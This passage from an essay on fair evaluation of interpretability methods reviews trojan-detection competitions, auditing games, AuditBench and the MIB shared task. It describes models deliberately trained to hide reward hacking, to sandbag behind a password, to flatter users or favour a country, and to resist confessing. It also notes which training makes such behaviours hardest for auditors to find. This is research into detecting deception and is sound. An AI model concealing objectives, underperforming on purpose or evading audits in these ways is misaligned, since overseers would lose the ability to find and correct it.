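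Up to this point, the benchmark had the same weakness as RAVEL and SAEBench, because a method with an author on the benchmark team had come first. The team then opened it to outsiders as a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

In the first of the competition's two parts, entrants had to beat the existing record of 49 per cent on the twelve published trojans. They knew the triggers, so they could tune a method until its pictures looked like a known trigger, such as a fork. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers rejected entries whose code did not reproduce the pictures, which ruled out drawing a fork by hand but still allowed this tuning.

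The second part was closer to a blind challenge. The network contained four more trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret, and each entrant had one guess per trojan. Entrants knew that all four triggers were everyday objects, and they could practise on the network's four published trojans of that kind.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) reports the results. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record in the first part, using a modified version of one of the organisers' two variants. Yun's team and one other entrant also identified all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entrants identified three, and the fifth, who used SNAFUE, identified only the spoon. SNAFUE was the organisers' other variant and had been among the best methods in their own benchmark. One user with four guesses is weak evidence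 against SNAFUE, but the organisers could not have obtained even that from a test they ran themselves.

The organisers had still built the network, chosen the measures and developed the method that the record-breaking entry was derived from. They had also chosen triggers that ordinary people would recognise. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* advised entrants that methods strongly biased towards certain kinds of picture should therefore do well, and named the organisers' own method as an example. Everyone could use this advice, but it suggests that the choice of triggers suited that method. Entrants could also find the secret triggers "by any means necessary", so a correct guess reflects the person's skill as well as the method's quality.

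### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and other people investigate the model without knowing what is hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal this. Three of the four investigating teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

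The investigators did not know the answer, so they could not have tuned their tools to it. But four attempts on one model are too few to rank the tools, and a team's success also depends on how well it chooses and combines them. The game also included no models with nothing wrong, so it did not test whether the teams could recognise one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models and stricter rules. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability on a test. One team prepared five models, including some that hid an ability and some harmless decoys with distracting habits, such as switching languages. A model could count as sandbagging only if a secret password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, which showed that it had the ability it was hiding.

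The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase and another 80 for the second, in which they could also train the models. A referee enforced the rules and judged the result. To win, the investigators had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90 per cent and every decoy no more than 50 per cent, and their evidence had to score at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so they did not win.

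After the game, both teams searched together for methods that might have worked and found several that seemed promising. Taylor and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that the investigators could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers. The same caution applies when a method succeeds on a toy model and the method's developers already knew the answer.

This game had only one investigating team, and its members and the model builders wrote the paper together. They came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. Ten models, including those from a trial game, were too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

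### AuditBench and its automated investigator

People cannot play an auditing game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent that starts each investigation afresh. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to train each behaviour into a language model and two to train the model not to confess. Using every combination gave 56 models.

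The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which has a helper model write many varied openings and shows the agent how the target model continues them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

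The same team built the models and the agent and tuned all the tools, including those that other people invented. It also made the three best tools, by adding helper models to simpler techniques. The team tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the published averages appear to include these 12. In one of the two successes the paper highlights, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success rate on one model from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. That model was among the 12, so the improvement may partly reflect the tuning.

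However, the team also had a stake in some of the losing tools. Several members had developed Petri, an automated auditing program, and the agent did worse with Petri's results than with chat alone (30.9 per cent). Aidan Ewart had helped introduce sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. Simple favouritism therefore does not explain the ranking well.

How the models were trained strongly affected the results. The best tool, which works with plain text, succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A neutral outside team could still have produced a misleading ranking if it had tested only models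 trained in one of these ways.

### The shared task on MIB

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit methods to MIB, the benchmark for methods that find circuits and variables. Entrants tuned their own methods on public data and uploaded the results, which the organisers scored on a hidden test set (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). In the indirect-object task, for example, the hidden sentences contained names and objects absent from the public training and test data.

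The hidden set prevented entrants from fitting their methods to particular test sentences. It did not include a list of correct circuits, because nobody has one for an ordinary language model. To score a proposed circuit, the organisers kept it intact, replaced signals in the rest of the model and measured how well the model's behaviour was preserved. MIB also includes a network from InterpBench with a planted circuit, but the published results include no entrant's score on it.

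Four teams submitted ten methods. Two of the teams shared eight members, and a third included two of the task's organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the third team's entry. The entry did especially well on one of the two measures for circuits, which compares the circuit's behaviour with the whole model's. Another team did best on the other measure, and the organisers named no clear winner. There is no sign that the organisers' entry benefited from the hidden data, but outsiders cannot check.

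The teams also had different amounts of computing power, and many did not test every combination of model and task. Arad and colleagues recommend directly comparing the amount of computation used.

The shared task also exposed a possible weakness in the measure of how well methods find variables. A new, more flexible method beat DAS, but a very flexible method can compute a variable itself and then appear to have found it in the network. A network known not to contain the variable could serve as a control, as the decoys did in the sandbagging game.

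### A design step by step

Organisers could combine the best parts of these tests. Suppose they want to know which of several methods best recovers the features a network represents.

1. A coordinator who has no method of their own announces the question. Developers who wish to enter state what their method is for, including the kinds of network it should handle, before anyone builds a testbed.
2. The coordinator asks several outside groups to build testbeds without telling them who has entered. Each group builds practice networks with public answers, test networks with secret answers, and at least one decoy without the planted features. The groups use different training recipes and show the coordinator that their planted answers are correct.
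3. Each group seals its answers by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the answer file. If the file also contains some random text, nobody can work out the answers from the code. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
4. The coordinator registers the measures before receiving any entries, along with rules for failed runs and doubtful answers. The SaTML organisers, for example, accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon and "flowerpot" for the potted plant. Both decisions seem fair, but it is easier to trust such decisions if the rule existed before the answers arrived.
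5. Developers tune their own methods on the practice networks, with equal limits on computing and working hours. They then submit a finished program, which the coordinator runs once on the test networks.
6. A separate team, which has developed none of the methods, also tunes and runs all of them, using only the published instructions and the same budgets. The difference between its scores and the developers' scores shows how much each method depends on expert users.
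7. Scorers receive the results under shuffled labels. A computer can compare learned directions with planted ones, but people may have to judge whether a description in words matches a planted feature. After the scores are final, the coordinator reveals the labels and publishes all the results and answers.

An experienced scorer might recognise a sparse autoencoder's results despite the shuffled labels, so the scorers should also have no stake in the methods.

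### Measuring the own-testbed advantage

This design would rank the methods, but it could not show how much developers' own testbeds favour them, because it excludes those testbeds. To measure that, each group of developers would also have to contribute the testbed from its own paper, and every method would have to run on every testbed. Nießl and colleagues exchanged study designs between pairs of developers in a similar way. With more groups, researchers could estimate the average advantage from a simple model:

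*s<sub>ij</sub>* = *m* + *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + *h*[*i* = *j*] + error

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of method *i* on the testbed made by the developers of method *j*, *m* is the general level of the scores, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how good method *i* is, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how easy the testbed is. The bracket equals 1 when a method runs on its own developers' testbed and 0 otherwise, so *h* is the advantage a method has on that testbed.

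The following scores are invented.

| | Testbed 1 | Testbed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Method 2 | 0.75 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

The bold scores on the diagonal are for methods tested on their own developers' testbeds. They average 0.875, and the other two scores average 0.725. The difference, 0.15, is the estimate of *h*.

The subtraction works because each method and each testbed appears once on the diagonal and once off it. Apart from error, the diagonal scores add up to 2*m* + *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + 2*h*, and the other two add up to the same amount without the 2*h*. The quality of the methods and the ease of the testbeds therefore cancel out, leaving 2*h*.

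If each group published only the results from its own testbed, readers would see two papers in which the new method wins by 0.15. The simplest reading of the full table is that the methods are equally good and both wins come entirely from *h*.

That reading depends on both groups having the same advantage. The table would contain the same four scores if the first group had an advantage of 0.30 and the second had none. Without that advantage, method 1 would score 0.60 on testbed 1, against 0.75 for method 2, so method 2 would be better by 0.15 on both testbeds. The estimate of 0.15 is still correct as an average, but it isn't enough to determine whose testbed is favourable or which method is better. Testbeds from outside groups would help, because method 2 should win on them by about 0.15 under the second explanation and tie under the first.

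Two methods are also too few to check the model itself. Two methods on two testbeds give four scores, and the model can fit any four scores exactly because it has four quantities to adjust. These are the general level, the difference between the methods, the difference between the testbeds, and *h*. With five methods and five testbeds, there would be 25 scores and only ten quantities to adjust.

More groups would also make the estimate of *h* more precise. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05, then with *k* methods and *k* testbeds the standard error is 0.05/√(*k* − 1), or 0.05 for two groups and 0.025 for five. Rerunning the same programs with new random numbers would help less, because part of the error comes from accidental matches between a method and a testbed, which rerunning would not remove.

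### Partiality, expertise and intended use

Even a precise estimate of *h* would not show why methods do better on their own developers' testbeds. Nießl and colleagues already considered partiality, expertise and intended use as explanations, and each could produce the invented table. Partiality would produce it if each group had fitted its testbed to its method, or the reverse.

Expertise could have the same effect. Suppose both testbeds are fair, but each group ran both methods on its own testbed and lacked the skill to set up the other group's method properly. If poor settings lowered both off-diagonal scores by 0.15, *h* would again be 0.15. Letting developers tune their own methods on both testbeds would remove this problem, but they might still know more about their own testbed, such as how many features to expect.

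The methods may also have different uses. Method 1 might be intended for features that form hierarchies, and method 2 for features that occur independently. If each group built a testbed for its method's purpose, both groups reported their results correctly. Method 1 would then be the better choice for a network that contains hierarchies, and *h* would measure the benefit of matching the method to the type of feature.

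Since the scores are identical in all three cases, only additional experiments could separate the explanations. If *h* shrinks when the same skilled outsiders run both methods on both testbeds, expertise was probably part of the cause. To examine intended use, the coordinator could ask an outside group to build a new testbed for the purpose that method 1's developers had stated in advance. If method 1 wins there by a similar margin, its developers' testbed probably represented that purpose fairly. If its lead disappears, something else about the original testbed must have helped it.

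These experiments would still not show whether anyone acted in bad faith, because a developer who honestly tunes a method on one testbed for a year may end up with the same advantage as one who secretly tries 50 testbeds.

### The costs of independence

The full design needs several groups to build testbeds, several to enter methods, and another to rerun everything. The shared task on MIB attracted only four teams, two of which had mostly the same members. The people best able to build testbeds often have methods of their own. Samuel Marks, for example, led the first auditing game and also worked on the sandbagging game, AuditBench and SAEBench. Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, also co-authored AuditBench. In such a small field, builders could probably guess who would enter.

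Groups could take turns, building testbeds in one round and entering methods in the next. A public body could also run the tests. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists past competitions, including a series of 27 tasks that NIST, the US standards agency, ran between 2020 and 2024. Entrants had to detect or remove trojans in 18 types of model, from image classifiers to language models. Such tasks do not necessarily test interpretability, because a program may detect a trojan without explaining how the network works, but they show that an outside organiser can keep producing new tests for years.

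Prizes need not be expensive. The SaTML competition offered $8,000 in total, along with co-authorship of its report. But entrants who become co-authors help write the official account of their own results, so the organisers should publish the scores separately.

As in DREAM, secret answers soon stop being useful for testing. The four SaTML triggers are now public, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released AuditBench's models and training data. Their agent can repeat an investigation with no memory of the last one, but the people who improve its tools do remember it. Organisers can reuse answers for longer if they withhold results. In the sandbagging game, the investigators did not learn their first-phase results, so they could examine the same five models again in the second phase.

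Language models have made it easier to create new hidden behaviours for each round of testing. For each AuditBench behaviour, an automated procedure wrote 40,000 training documents. But if organisers reuse the procedure in every round, developers can learn its peculiarities even when each hidden behaviour is new.

An independent testbed can still be unrealistic. Casper and colleagues warn that planted trojans tend to link trigger and response very strongly, so they may be much easier to find than ordinary faults. Sheshadri and colleagues are similarly concerned that the narrow additional training they used to create hidden behaviours may leave clear traces in a small part of the network. Behaviours that emerge gradually in ordinary training could be more spread out and harder to find.

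Using several groups of builders does not solve this problem if they all work the same way. AuditBench's main experiments and the sandbagging game both started from the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and added the hidden behaviour by further training. A method that only detects traces of such training could do well on every testbed of this kind. In the model above, this would increase the method's *a<sub>i</sub>* and leave *h* unchanged, so the method would appear to work well in general. Tests on ordinary models, like most of those in MIB, avoid this danger but have no planted answer to check against.
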